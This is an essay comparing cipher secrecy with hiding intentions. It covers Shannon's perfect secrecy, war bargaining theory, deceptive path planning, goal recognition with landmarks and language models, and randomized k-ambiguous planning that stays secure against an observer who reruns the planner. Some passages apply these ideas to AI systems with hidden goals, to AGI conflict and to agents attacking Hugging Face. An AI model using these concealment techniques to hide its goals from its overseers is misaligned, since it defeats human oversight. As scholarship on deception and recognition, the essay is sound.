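# Why hiding intentions differs from hiding encrypted messages

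## How hiding a message differs from hiding a plan

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone who holds a short secret, the key, can read it. People, states and AI systems may also have intentions to hide. An intention is what an agent has decided to bring about, as distinct from what it is able to do. For example, a general may have enough troops to take a city but not intend to take it.

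Messages and plans often overlap as secrets, since the message an army encrypts is frequently the order that states its plan. An enemy can hold a ciphertext, the scrambled form of a message, for decades without learning what it says. But carrying out the plan requires fuel deliveries, field hospitals and columns of trucks, and the enemy may see all of these before the first shot. This difference is the basis for an argument that nobody can protect intentions the way ciphers protect messages. Part of that argument is correct, and which part depends on exactly what a cipher does.

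### What a cipher hides

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon enciphered the words NOW IS THE with the key GAH. The sender numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25, repeats the key under the message, and adds each pair of letters, starting again from A after Z. N (13) plus G (6) gives 19, which is T. W (22) plus H (7) gives 29, which wraps round to 3, or D. The ciphertext is TODOSANE, and the recipient subtracts GAH to get the message back. The sender can replace the key in a moment and keep the same method of adding letters.

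In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Under the second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher must stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except the key. An army can't rely on keeping its method secret, because armies lose equipment and clerks take bribes. Replacing a key is easy, but replacing the method requires new machines and new training for everyone who used the old one.

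Shannon assumed that the enemy "knows the system". He defended this assumption as pessimistic, and therefore safe, and as realistic in the long run. He compared it with game theory, where the analyst assumes that the opponent finds out one's strategy.

An enemy who knows the system can still calculate. Before the interception the enemy gives each possible message M some probability P(M), and after seeing the ciphertext E revises it by Bayes' theorem:

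P(M | E) = P(M) × P(E | M) / P(E)

Shannon defined perfect secrecy as the case in which this revision changes nothing, whatever E is. This holds exactly when P(E | M) is the same for every message, so that every message was equally likely to produce the intercepted ciphertext. His smallest example has two messages, yes and no, and two keys. Under key A, yes becomes 0 and no becomes 1, and key B reverses this. If the keys are equally likely, an enemy who was 70% sure of "yes" is still 70% sure after intercepting a 0, because "no" would have produced a 0 just as often.

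Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. The one-time pad meets this requirement with a random key as long as the message, which the sender and recipient share and use only once, so no amount of computing can break it.

### Why computing power favours the side that encrypts

Most ciphers use much shorter keys, so the enemy can in principle try every possible key. A key of n binary digits (bits) has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles this brute-force search while adding almost no work for the user. If computers become a thousand times faster, the user can restore the old level of safety by adding ten bits, which multiplies the search by 1,024.

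Shannon considered a key with 26! possible values, the number of ways to order the alphabet. Such a key fits on a small slip of paper, but he estimated that a machine trying a million keys a second would take about 3 × 10^12 years, on average, to find it. (He took 26! as 2 × 10^26. It is nearer to 4 × 10^26, so the answer should be about double.) IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), by Matt Blaze, Whitfield Diffie, Ron Rivest and four colleagues, recommended that businesses use keys of at least 75 bits to protect data at the time and at least 90 bits to protect it for another 20 years. The extra 15 bits take up about as much storage as two typed letters and multiply the number of possible keys by 32,768.

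All this assumes that the enemy has no better method than trying whole keys. Simple substitution, in which each letter has one fixed substitute, has 26! keys but can be broken with pencil and paper because a codebreaker can test part of a key. Shannon considered this the crucial weakness of most ciphers. The codebreaker guesses which symbol stands for E, checks the guess against the letter counts, and goes on from there. If each test rules out half of the remaining keys, 88 tests are enough. Designers of good ciphers therefore make sure that a partly correct key yields nothing readable.

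A plan is harder to hide than an encrypted message. An observer who learns only that the trucks are heading north can rule out every goal in the south. The planner also has no equivalent of a longer encryption key to make the plan harder to uncover. Faster computers may help the planner find a more misleading route, but they also help the observer sort satellite pictures, and the misleading route still takes fuel.

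### The argument in premises

The argument about plans goes like this:

1. A plan has effects only through actions.
2. Actions happen in a world that the agent shares with others.
3. Preparations, meaning actions that an agent takes before the decisive one because the plan needs them, differ according to the goal.
4. So observers can learn the goal before the agent reaches it.

The conclusion follows only in a weak sense. If the premises are true, evidence about the goal exists somewhere before the plan is complete, but they don't guarantee that anyone will collect it and interpret it correctly in time.

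The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and Shannon's condition lets us state exactly what that premise denies. A plan would have perfect secrecy if every candidate goal were equally likely to produce the actions seen so far, but usually they are not equally likely. Suppose an observer puts the chance of an attack at 10% and of an exercise at 90%, and armies set up field hospitals before 90% of attacks and 30% of exercises. Seeing field hospitals then raises the chance of an attack to 25%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 50%.

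A military planner can keep field hospitals from giving away an attack by setting them up for every exercise too, but this takes many more hospitals. In a cipher, the key hides the link between message and ciphertext with very little computation, and the recipient uses the same key to recover the message. An army can't scramble its movements in the same way and still get across a river.

Premise 3 needs the most testing. A convoy on a road that serves several towns can leave an observer unsure of its destination, but only to a degree that can be calculated. If the opponent knows the planner's method, Kerckhoffs's condition requires that a secret key alone keep the plan hidden, and it is not obvious what could serve as that key. An army on exercise makes many of the same preparations as an army about to attack. This is how observers mistook Egypt's attack preparations for an exercise in 1973,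 and may have mistaken a NATO exercise for attack preparations in 1983.

Premise 1 is less obvious than it looks once we ask what a secret is worth before anyone acts on it. In a repeated game, a player who knows something the opponent doesn't can benefit from it only by using it, and using it reveals it. A language model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download is a test of the same premise if it can have a goal that none of its actions has yet shown. Whether publishing the weights exposes the goal is a separate question.

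In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack bears on premise 2 because the agents acted inside computer systems, where an outsider depends on whatever records exist. Russia's military build-up before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 meets the first three premises about as well as any real case could, so it tests the step to 4.

### What favours the planner

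In one respect, a plan can be easier to hide than an encrypted message, because it has to stay secret only until it is carried out. Some messages also need only brief secrecy. Kerckhoffs thought that tactical messages mattered for a few hours, and Shannon was content with a cipher that delays the enemy until the information is obsolete. But whoever intercepts a diplomatic telegram can store it and wait twenty years for a better machine, which is why the fifteen extra bits of key are needed. The observer of a plan can't wait, because an analyst who identifies the landing beach the day after the landing is too late to help the defenders prepare.

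The observer also gets no confirmation of a correct guess, whereas a codebreaker usually does. Shannon showed how quickly that confirmation can come by applying a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount and so has only 26 keys, to a text that began in the middle of the word "increases". After one letter, nearly any shift was possible. After three, four candidates shared about 97% of the probability. After four, two were left, and the wrong one, PERN, was more probable than the right one, CREA, by 63% to 37%. After the fifth, only one shift still gave plausible English. Even with a simple substitution cipher, about 50 letters nearly always leave only one readable solution.

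A codebreaker can usually recognize a correct decryption because it reads as English, but an observer of troop movements has no comparable check. An attack and an exercise meant to look like an attack can both explain the same trucks, and the correct explanation looks no different from the false one. The general may not even have decided yet whether to attack. A message is fixed by the time anyone intercepts it, but a general can call off an attack after an observer has correctly identified the intention, perhaps because the observer announced it publicly. The warning is then recorded as a false alarm, even though it was correct when the observer gave it.

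Shannon set aside "concealment systems", such as invisible ink or a message inside an innocent text, as mainly a psychological problem. He dealt only with cases in which the enemy knows that there is a message to solve. Planners often rely on concealment, hoping that nobody suspects a plan at all. An enemy who cannot read a message may still learn that one was sent, and Shannon's remedy was to encipher and send a blank when there was nothing to say. An army could similarly mobilise regularly with no attack in mind, but this would cost more than sending blank messages.

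### Private information and war

Hidden intentions are one of the standard explanations of war between rational opponents. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why such opponents fight at all, since war costs both sides something and there should be a settlement beforehand that both prefer. In his example, two states divide $100, and a war costs each of them $20. If each puts its chance of winning everything at one half, war is worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. If each is certain of victory, war is worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both.

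Ignorance alone can't explain such a disagreement, since the two sides could tell each other what they know. In 1914 German leaders might have asked the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Fearon's explanation is that states have private information about their strength and their willingness to fight, and incentives to misrepresent it. Strength is a capability, while willingness to fight is a conditional intention. A state may exaggerate its resolve to get a better deal. It may also play down its strength or resolve to protect the chances of a first strike or to avoid looking like the aggressor.

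Suppose state A would demand less after a tough announcement from state B. B would then make the announcement whether or not it meant to fight, so A would learn nothing from it. This is Shannon's perfect secrecy without a cipher, because every kind of opponent sends the same message. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation. Fearon pointed out that such signals can themselves create a real risk of war.

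Even if states could read each other's intentions better, Fearon's other main cause of war would remain, which is that states cannot bind themselves to a bargain. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objected that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is therefore like explaining why a coin came up heads.

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines the problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the same series, considers a remedy unavailable to governments. Two AI systems could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have the copies report back only what the bargain requires. A system could then prove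 how strong it is without revealing the secret technology that makes it strong.

Clifton gave three reasons why such systems might still fight for lack of information. Building a more transparent successor takes time, and a system that stops to do it may fall behind a rival. Systems may become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect an opponent. And an opponent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that a system can learn it only by simulating what the opponent would do in many situations, which takes a lot of computation.

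Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, is more pessimistic about conflict between AI systems and people. He applies Fearon's model and expects information failures to be especially likely there, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and people can't interpret how the systems work. One difference between the accounts is that in Clifton's remedy one advanced system examines another, while in Goldstein's case humans examine a machine. Clifton's third reason applies to both cases. Even with a perfect copy of the opponent, an observer would still have to work out what it would do.

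## A convoy with several possible destinations

A convoy is a simple test of premise 3, that actions differ according to the goal, because all it does is drive and an observer can follow every turn. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) describes a hypothetical convoy escorting an important passenger to one of five possible destinations. The observer plans to send an assassin as soon as the destination is clear, so the convoy tries to take a route that keeps the observer unsure or wrong about it for as much of the journey as possible.

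### How the observer infers the destination

Computer scientists call the observer's task goal recognition, which means inferring which of several candidate goals an agent is pursuing from the actions seen so far. Early programs compared those actions with a library of known plans. In 2009 and 2010 Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with the assumption that agents prefer efficient plans. For each candidate goal, their 2010 program compares the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions with the most efficient plan that leaves out at least some of them. The goal is probable if including the actions makes the plan little or no less efficient.

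On a map the calculation is much simpler, because the observer needs only the starting point and the current position. Let d(x, y) be the length of the shortest route from x to y. If the convoy started at S and is now at N, the score of a possible destination G is

d(N, G) − d(S, G)

and the destination with the lowest score is the most probable. The score falls by one for every kilometre of real progress towards G. Suppose a convoy set out from a place 10 km from both a port and an airfield, and is now 5 km from the port and 7 km from the airfield. The port scores −5 and the airfield −3, so the port is more probable. It makes no difference how the convoy got to its present position. The observer can therefore work out the most probable destination for every point on the map before the convoy leaves.

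To turn scores into probabilities, the observer also needs some idea of how directly convoys drive. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) uses a parameter α for this. In a simplified version of its rule, the probability of a destination is proportional to exp(−score/α). The port in the example has a probability of about 88% when α is 1 km, but only 55% when α is 10 km, which describes an observer who expects drivers to wander.

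If α is very large, the observer continues to consider every destination equally probable whatever the convoy does. Savas and colleagues pointed out that nobody can mislead such an observer, and the agent in their simulations took the shortest route. But this observer also learns nothing from watching. Its model of how convoys behave is so poor that the convoy gets the benefit of Shannon's perfect secrecy without any effort.

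### Showing the false and hiding the real

Masters and Sardina borrowed two ideas, "showing the false" and "hiding the real", from older writing on deception in war and diplomacy. A decoy goal is one that the agent doesn't have but that also fits its actions so far. An agent shows the false when it makes a decoy goal look more probable than the true one. It hides the real when it makes at least one other goal look just as probable as the true one.

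Suppose the convoy is going to the port and the airfield is a decoy. Both are 10 km from the start and 8 km from each other, in open country where vehicles can drive in straight lines. To show the false, the convoy can drive to the airfield first and then to the port, which takes 18 km. The observer favours the airfield until the convoy is halfway from there to the port. To hide the real, the convoy can drive straight to the point halfway between the two places and then turn towards the port, which takes about 13.2 km. Until the turn, the convoy is equally far from both places, so the observer gives each a 50% probability.

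Both routes stop deceiving the observer at the same place, 4 km from the port. Masters and Sardina call this the last deceptive point, the last place on a path where the observer does not yet rate the true goal the most probable. They measured its position by the agent's remaining distance to the goal rather than by how long the deception has lasted. A convoy could circle the airfield all afternoon and mislead the observer for hours, but it would get no closer to the port before the observer recognised its destination.

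The two routes may not work equally well on a human observer. A person who sees the convoy reach the airfield and drive on will conclude that the airfield was not the destination. The cost-based program uses only the convoy's current position, so it still ranks the airfield as the most likely destination for another 4 km.

An observer who sees everything will eventually learn the convoy's destination, because the convoy has to arrive there and stop. Masters and Sardina made this explicit by assuming one further observation after the arrival, in which the observer sees that the convoy has stayed. Without that observation, the port might be just a stop on the way to somewhere else. The convoy can only choose how close it gets before the observer knows its destination, whereas the recipient of an encrypted message can read it without showing anything to the enemy.

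### The radius within which no step can deceive

There is a distance from the true goal within which the observer will always rate that goal the most probable, whatever route the convoy takes. Let G be the true goal and D a decoy. Suppose that at some place N the decoy still looks at least as probable as the true goal. Then its score is no higher:

d(N, D) − d(S, D) ≤ d(N, G) − d(S, G)

The distance from N to D must also be at least d(G, D) − d(N, G). Otherwise a driver could get from G to D more quickly by going through N, and d(G, D) would not be the shortest route. Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives

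d(N, G) ≥ [d(G, D) + d(S, G) − d(S, D)] / 2

So the decoy can mislead the observer only at places at least this far from the true goal. If there are several decoys, the limit is the smallest of these values, because the convoy needs only one of them to look plausible:

radius = minimum over all decoys D of [d(G, D) + d(S, G) − d(S, D)] / 2

Masters and Sardina derived the same formula by finding the point on the shortest route between G and D where the two scores are equal. A real road map may have no junction exactly there, in which case the convoy has to stop deceiving a little earlier, so the formula gives a lower bound. The formula also assumes that each road is equally long in both directions.

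In the example, the radius is (8 + 10 − 10)/2 = 4 km, which gives the observer four minutes to act if the convoy travels at 60 km/h. If the airfield were only 2 km from the port, and still 10 km from the start, the radius would be 1 km and the observer would have one minute. An assassin who needs ten minutes to get into position would be too late in both cases, even though the observer had identified the destination before the convoy arrived.

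The position of the decoy matters as well as its distance from the goal. If the airfield is 8 km beyond the port on the same road, it is 18 km from the start, and the radius is (8 + 10 − 18)/2 = 0. Every kilometre towards the port is also a kilometre towards the airfield, so the observer cannot tell which is the destination until the convoy stops. Premise 3 is false for that whole journey. If the airfield is instead on the road to the port, 2 km from the start, it is still 8 km from the port, but the radius is (8 + 10 − 2)/2 = 8 km. The convoy then reveals its destination as soon as it drives past the airfield.

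### What deception costs, and what computing can buy

Masters and Sardina tested their ideas on 50 route-planning problems set on maps from computer games, adding three extra candidate destinations to each. The shortest routes had an average length of 216. Driving to a decoy first deceived the cost-based observer up to the radius in every problem, but raised the average length to 375, or 74% more. Heading straight for the tipping point near the goal raised it to only 245. However, these routes often revealed the true destination earlier, and only 76% of them were deceptive halfway to the radius.

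The best method deleted from the map every place where the true goal would look most probable, then searched for the shortest route through what was left. These routes were deceptive all the way to the radius and had an average length of 249, only 15% longer than the shortest routes. Even the shortest routes left the observer unsure or wrong halfway to the radius in 40% of problems, because roads to different places often start out the same.

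Finding the best routes took several thousand times as long as finding the shortest ones. Masters and Sardina explained that their program had calculated the probabilities during the search, and that a planner who calculated them in advance for a familiar map would lose little time. More computing can therefore make deceptive routes faster to find, but it can't reduce the radius, because the formula contains only distances. A convoy that needs a smaller radius has to find a destination with a better-placed decoy.

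A deadline can also rule out deception. Savas and colleagues planned routes on a map of Manhattan, using real traffic speeds, and required an 80% chance of arriving on time. With a 30-minute deadline, the agent took the shortest route to its destination. With 40 minutes, it crossed to the other side of the road network and headed towards the decoy before turning to its true goal.

The observer may also be able to close some roads and slow down others. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, modelled an observer who makes whichever of these changes should delay the agent most, given the observer's current beliefs about the destination. In their simulations, planning for such an observer gave faster journeys than either planning for the worst case or deceiving someone who only watches. But this held only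 when the observer intervened during the part of the journey where deception still mattered. The convoy may only need to mislead the observer until the roadblocks are in place.

### When the observer's assumptions are wrong

The formula for the radius assumes that the observer sees every step, initially considers all destinations equally likely, expects drivers to prefer short routes, and doesn't expect to be deceived. If the observer misses some steps, for instance, the convoy has more room to hide its destination.

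Unequal starting probabilities move the tipping point. Under the exponential rule, the radius for a single decoy changes by (α/2) × ln(p/q), where p is the observer's initial probability for the true goal and q the one for the decoy. Suppose α is 1 km and the observer initially thinks the airfield is four times as likely as the port. The radius then shrinks from 4 km to about 3.3 km. A convoy with a long record of driving to the airfield can therefore get a little closer to the port before the observer changes their mind.

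People don't necessarily reason like the cost-based program, so Savas and colleagues tested deceptive routes on human observers. They recruited 320 people online, showed each person part of one route on a small map with two possible goals, and asked where the agent was going. Routes that went to the decoy first, as Masters and Sardina had suggested, misled people until about halfway along. So did routes from Savas and colleagues' own method, which produced ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest route.

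In a second test, with 240 people and four possible goals, the decoy-first method did much worse. Savas and colleagues had chosen the decoy nearest to the true goal, but the shortest route already passed through that decoy, so going there first was no detour. Masters and Sardina's formula would have shown that this was a poor choice, because it also counts the distance from the start. For a decoy on the direct route, the formula gives a radius equal to the whole distance from decoy to goal.

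In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) studied an observer who expects deception. They modelled the problem as a game between an attacker, who must reach one of two goals, and a defender, who watches. At every step the defender sends some resources to one of the goals and can't move them later. The attacker wants to face as little defence as possible on arrival. If the defender knew the goal from the start, the attacker would take the shortest route, and the defence there would equal the length of that route.

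The solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. In one example, both sides know that the attacker's goal is the first one with 60% probability and the second with 40%. An attacker bound for the second goal always begins on a stretch of road that could lead to either. An attacker bound for the first goal leaves this stretch early one time in three. The chance that an attacker is bound for the first goal and stays on the shared stretch past the early turning is therefore 60% × 2/3, or 40%, the same as for the second goal. If the attacker stays on, a defender who knows all of this and sees every step still can't tell which goal is the true one.

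Deception helped only an attacker bound for the less likely goal. An attacker bound for the more likely goal met an expected 15 units of defence, the same as if the defender had known the goal from the start, and no detour could reduce this. The average over both goals was 11.4, so an attacker bound for the less likely goal met an expected 6. An unsuspecting defender using the cost-based rule would have averaged 11.0 against the same attacker, so suspicion added only 0.4 units on average. However, an attacker who knew that the defender was unsuspecting could have chosen routes to exploit this.

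How much the attacker gained depended mostly on the map. From some starting points, the best strategy was to drive straight to the true goal. In simulations on randomly generated grids, adding obstacles lowered the average benefit of deception but made it vary more, because some obstacles forced the routes apart early and others kept them together for longer. Routes that hid the true goal also did better against the suspicious defender than routes that suggested a false one. Earlier experiments had found the second kind more deceptive, possibly because an obvious feint works well on someone who has no reason to suspect one, so Savas and colleagues had tested only that kind on people.

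### Actions that a plan cannot avoid

Most plans involve more than driving, and for these the observer can look for landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. If only one bridge leads to the port, crossing it is a landmark for the port. A planner can add misleading actions but can't reach the goal without completing its landmarks.

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) builds a recognition method on this idea. Its landmarks include facts that must be true at some point in every successful plan, as well as actions. The program lists the landmarks for each candidate goal, works out what fraction of them the agent has already achieved, and picks the goal with the highest fraction. It can also fill in gaps in the observations. If a lorry must pass through A and B to reach C, a sighting at C shows that it has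 been through both.

In their example, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. The observer sees it take block E off block A and put it on block D. The agent has now achieved 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD, so the program outputs RED.

This is the right answer, but the lead is very thin. Both RED and BED need E on top of D, so the two moves fit them equally well. RED is ahead only because block R was free from the start, while block B had another block on top of it. A landmark helps the observer only if the other candidate goals don't share it, just as a road helps only if it doesn't lead to several towns.

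*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) compared this method with several language models. The problems came from four standard planning domains: stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages by lorry and moving containers with dock robots. Each problem had an average of 14.5 candidate goals. The language models included GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the experiments, and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. The language models received a description of the domain, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples.

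A recogniser could return several goals as equally likely, and its answer counted as correct if the true goal was among them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the average number of goals returned.

| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% (1.3) | 47.3% (4.6) | 67.3% (4.9) |
| 30% | 59.4% (1.2) | 37.1% (2.0) | 68.5% (3.5) |
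| 50% | 69.0% (1.1) | 45.5% (1.7) | 76.7% (2.7) |
| 70% | 87.4% (1.1) | 55.0% (1.4) | 85.5% (2.0) |
| 100% | 98.8% (1.2) | 78.5% (1.3) | 96.9% (1.3) |

With 10% of the actions seen, GPT-OSS-20B looks much better than the landmark method, but it named almost five goals each time. A list of five towns is little help to a defender who has troops for only one. To correct for this, Gusmão and colleagues gave a correct answer less credit the more goals it contained. On this measure, the scores at 10% were 39.4% for the landmark method, 27.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 14.9% for GPT-5.4.

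GPT-5.4 did worse after seeing 30% of the actions than after seeing 10%, because it narrowed its answers faster than the evidence justified. In one problem it reduced the candidates to four, including the right one, and then chose a wrong one. It also struggled with long plans. In the dock-robot problems, where the complete plans averaged about 52 actions, it identified the true goal in only 54% of cases after seeing every action. The prompt may have made the task harder, since it required the models to give their probabilities before explaining their reasoning.

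The landmark method needed about three seconds per problem, and its accuracy rose steadily with the number of actions it saw. Its main limit was the amount of evidence, which agrees with the result for the convoy. These figures probably overstate how well an observer could give early warning of an enemy's plan, because none of the agents in the test was trying to deceive anyone. The observed actions also came from random points in the whole plan, so a 10% sample could include the last action, whereas someone watching a convoy after a tenth of its journey has seen only the first tenth. The 98.8% figure is for an observer who has already watched the agent finish.

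### An observer who learns from earlier journeys

A convoy that makes the same kind of journey every week has a further problem, because the observer eventually finds out where each journey ended. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated 400 consecutive journeys on grid maps with five candidate destinations. The observer was a small neural network that they had first trained on honest, direct routes.

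On each journey, the observer saw the first 40% to 60% of the route and assigned a probability to each destination. It then learned the full route and the true destination, and adjusted its weights to predict better next time. The agent also got some feedback by seeing the probabilities the observer had assigned. Cao and colleagues repeated the whole sequence 100 times for each route-planning method.

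One planner used a fixed method to keep the convoy's destination ambiguous. It did well at first because the observer had seen only direct routes in training. But its routes kept much the same shape, and the observer learned which opening moves went with which destinations. By the last journey, the observer could recognise the true destination early in the route. A fixed method of deception gives the convoy away once the observer has seen enough examples of it.

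A second planner changed its routes after every journey in response to the observer's latest probabilities. This helped less than one might expect, because the planner was always adjusting to the observer as it had been on the previous journey, and the observer had since learned from that journey. The planner's routes stayed close to a single pattern.

Cao and colleagues therefore designed a planner that is also meant to account for how the observer will change. After every two journeys, it revises the starting point for its adjustments, choosing one that should still work once the observer has learned more. Its routes became more varied over the 400 journeys, and it kept the observer's probability for the true destination lower than any other method did. The tradeoff was slightly longer routes. When they made the revision after every journey instead, most of the advantage over the simpler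 adapting planner disappeared.

In another experiment, pirates headed for the destination the observer thought most probable and tried to intercept the agent on the way. Cao and colleagues measured how often they succeeded after the observer had learned from 50, 200 and 400 journeys. The capture rate rose with more journeys for every method, but much more slowly for the best one. Even that planner had an advantage a real convoy would seldom have. After each journey, it received the exact probabilities the observer had assigned to the destinations, whereas a real convoy might learn only whether anyone had been waiting for it.

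## A planner whose method is known to its opponent

In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the observer had to watch many journeys to learn a planner's habits. An opponent who steals the planner's software can learn them without watching any. A good cipher stays secure after its software is stolen because its key is still secret, but the convoy had nothing that could serve as a key, since its observer saw every turn.

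A planner can do better under partial observability, where the observer sees only some actions or can't tell some of them apart. Different plans can then look the same to the observer, and the planner can choose among them in secret.

### Goals hidden among several candidates

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, studied a robot whose observer knows the starting state, what every action does, and which goals the robot might have, but not which of those goals is the true one. The observer also doesn't see the actions themselves. It sees only the signal each action produces, and several different actions can produce the same signal.

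The observer keeps a list of the situations the world could be in. After each signal, the observer applies every action that could have produced the signal to every situation on the list, and the results become the new list. When the robot has finished, the observer checks which candidate goals hold in at least one situation on the list. Kulkarni and colleagues call a plan k-ambiguous if it achieves the true goal and if at least k candidate goals, including the true one, pass this check.

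One example starts with a tower of four blocks, which are B, C, A and D from top to bottom. The robot's goal is to put A on B, and the decoy goals are B on C and D on C. The observer learns only whether the robot has lifted a block off the table or off another block, or put one on the table or on another block.

The shortest plan takes six actions. The robot moves B to the table, moves C to the table, then lifts A off D and puts it on B. The signals never identify a block, but they still reveal the goal. At first the robot could lift only B off another block, then only C, then only A. The observer doesn't know which block A is on now, but B, C and D must all be on the table, so neither decoy goal can hold.

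To hide the goal, Kulkarni and colleagues' program added six more actions. The robot picks up C and puts it down, does the same with D, then picks up C again and puts it on D. As far as the observer can tell, the last move might have put B on C or D on C, so all three goals now pass the check. (The last two actions would have been enough. Kulkarni and colleagues themselves called such extra moves "time-wasting".)

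All three goals are possible, but not equally likely. Twelve arrangements of the blocks fit the signals. A is on B in four of them, B is on C in one, and D is on C in one. The arrangement with D on C also has A on B. An observer who counts arrangements will still guess the true goal, A on B.

Kulkarni and colleagues also let the robot send signals without acting, much as Shannon suggested enciphering blanks when there was no message to send. This helps only if imitating the signal of a real action takes the robot less effort than performing the action.

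The observer in this framework receives the signals only after the robot has finished. This is a harder test of hiding than giving the observer the signals earlier, because if k complete plans fit all the signals, they also fit the first few, so the goal is at least as ambiguous at every earlier moment. The goal can stay ambiguous after the robot has achieved it. In a demonstration with a real robot, the robot distracted a person by asking them to stir, then poured sugar into a cup. The person could tell only that it had picked up and poured an ingredient, which might have been salt, though they could still find out by tasting it.

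### The rerunning attack and its repair

This method fails Kerckhoffs's condition. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledged that it hides the goal only from an observer without access to the robot's planning process. They suggested adding random noise to the search as a defence.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, explained the attack and proposed a more exact repair. The program always gives the same output for the same input. An opponent with a copy can therefore run it once for each candidate goal and see which run reproduces the signals. (Someone with an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, could test guesses about its instructions in a similar way.)

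Suppose a lorry delivers to one of two warehouses inside a walled dockyard. Warehouse 1 is 1 km from the north gate and 3 km from the south gate, while warehouse 2 is 3 km from the north gate and 1 km from the south gate. An observer outside sees only which gate the lorry uses. The lorry can reach either warehouse through either gate, so every plan is 2-ambiguous. But if the lorry's software always picks the gate nearer to its destination, an opponent who has the software knows that a lorry using the north gate is going to warehouse 1.

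The driver can fix this by tossing a coin. On heads, the driver runs the software with the true warehouse. On tails, the driver runs it with the other warehouse, enters by the gate it recommends, and then drives to the true one. The driver now uses the north gate half the time, whichever warehouse is the true one. This is Shannon's smallest example again, with the warehouses as the two messages, the gates as the two ciphertexts and the coin toss as the key. The average drive inside the dockyard rises from 1 km to 2 km.

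Sreedharan and colleagues' general version works the same way. The planner chooses a random set of k candidate goals that includes the true one. It draws one of them, runs the program as if that were the true goal, and notes the signals the resulting plan would produce. It then carries out a plan for the true goal that produces the same signals. An opponent who reruns the program can discover which goal the planner drew, but that goal is the true one only one time in k.

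They concluded that the opponent can't identify the true goal with probability above 1/k, even with unlimited computing power. In this respect the repaired method resembles the one-time pad. The guarantee depends on several conditions.

The goals must be independent of one another, and in a related result Sreedharan and colleagues also require them to be equally probable at the start. The second requirement matters a lot. If the opponent already thinks that 90% of deliveries go to warehouse 1, the coin doesn't change that estimate, and the opponent will guess right far more than half the time. With more candidates, hiding among a few of them can even make the opponent more confident in the most likely one. Suppose four goals have starting probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the signals fit only the first and the third. The first goal's probability then rises to about 86%.

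The planner also needs a fresh random draw each time, but it should keep the same decoys for as long as its goal stays the same. If it hides its goal first among A and B and then among A and C, an opponent who knows that the goal hasn't changed can work out that it is A.

The hardest condition to meet is physical, because each of the k goals must have a plan that produces the same signals. The key is easy to generate, since ten coin tosses are enough to choose among 1,024 goals. But a longer key can't add goals if the dockyard has only two warehouses.

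*Explicability?*, a survey of this field by Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), describes a stricter kind of security, in which the program produces the same signals for every candidate goal. In the dockyard, the lorry would always use the north gate. The opponent would learn nothing by rerunning the software, and the planner wouldn't need to toss a coin. A cipher that turned every message into the same ciphertext would also be perfectly secret, but it would be useless because the recipient couldn't recover the message. A planner avoids this problem because the driver doesn't need the signals to know which warehouse to go to.

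### A public rule and a secret draw

Always using the north gate hides the warehouse but reveals the gate. An opponent who wants to ambush the lorry may care only about the gate, in which case choosing the gate by coin toss is useful again.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed this kind of problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). A player who uses a mixed strategy chooses among several actions at random, with fixed odds. They pointed out that choosing this way protects a player from being found out, since the opponent can't discover a choice the player hasn't made yet.

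Von Neumann and Morgenstern took one of their examples from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, and Professor Moriarty is following to kill him. The train stops once, at Canterbury. Each man has to choose where to get off without knowing the other's choice. In the example, Moriarty gets 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover.

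Holmes's best strategy is to get off at Canterbury with a probability of 60%. Suppose he announces this in the newspapers. If Moriarty goes to Dover, he catches Holmes 40% of the time and expects 40 points. If he goes to Canterbury, he catches Holmes 60% of the time but loses 50 points the other 40% of the time, so he still expects 40 points. The announcement doesn't help Moriarty. The attackers in Rostobaya and colleagues' game relied on the same principle, since the defender knew how often they left the shared road early but not whether they would do so this time.

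Holmes can choose his destination at random because either station might save him. A general who needs to capture a particular city can't do this and, like the lorry driver, has to randomize something else, such as which route to take or which decoy to imitate. Holmes's secret also lasts only until he steps onto the platform, whereas the lorry's destination can stay hidden after the delivery.

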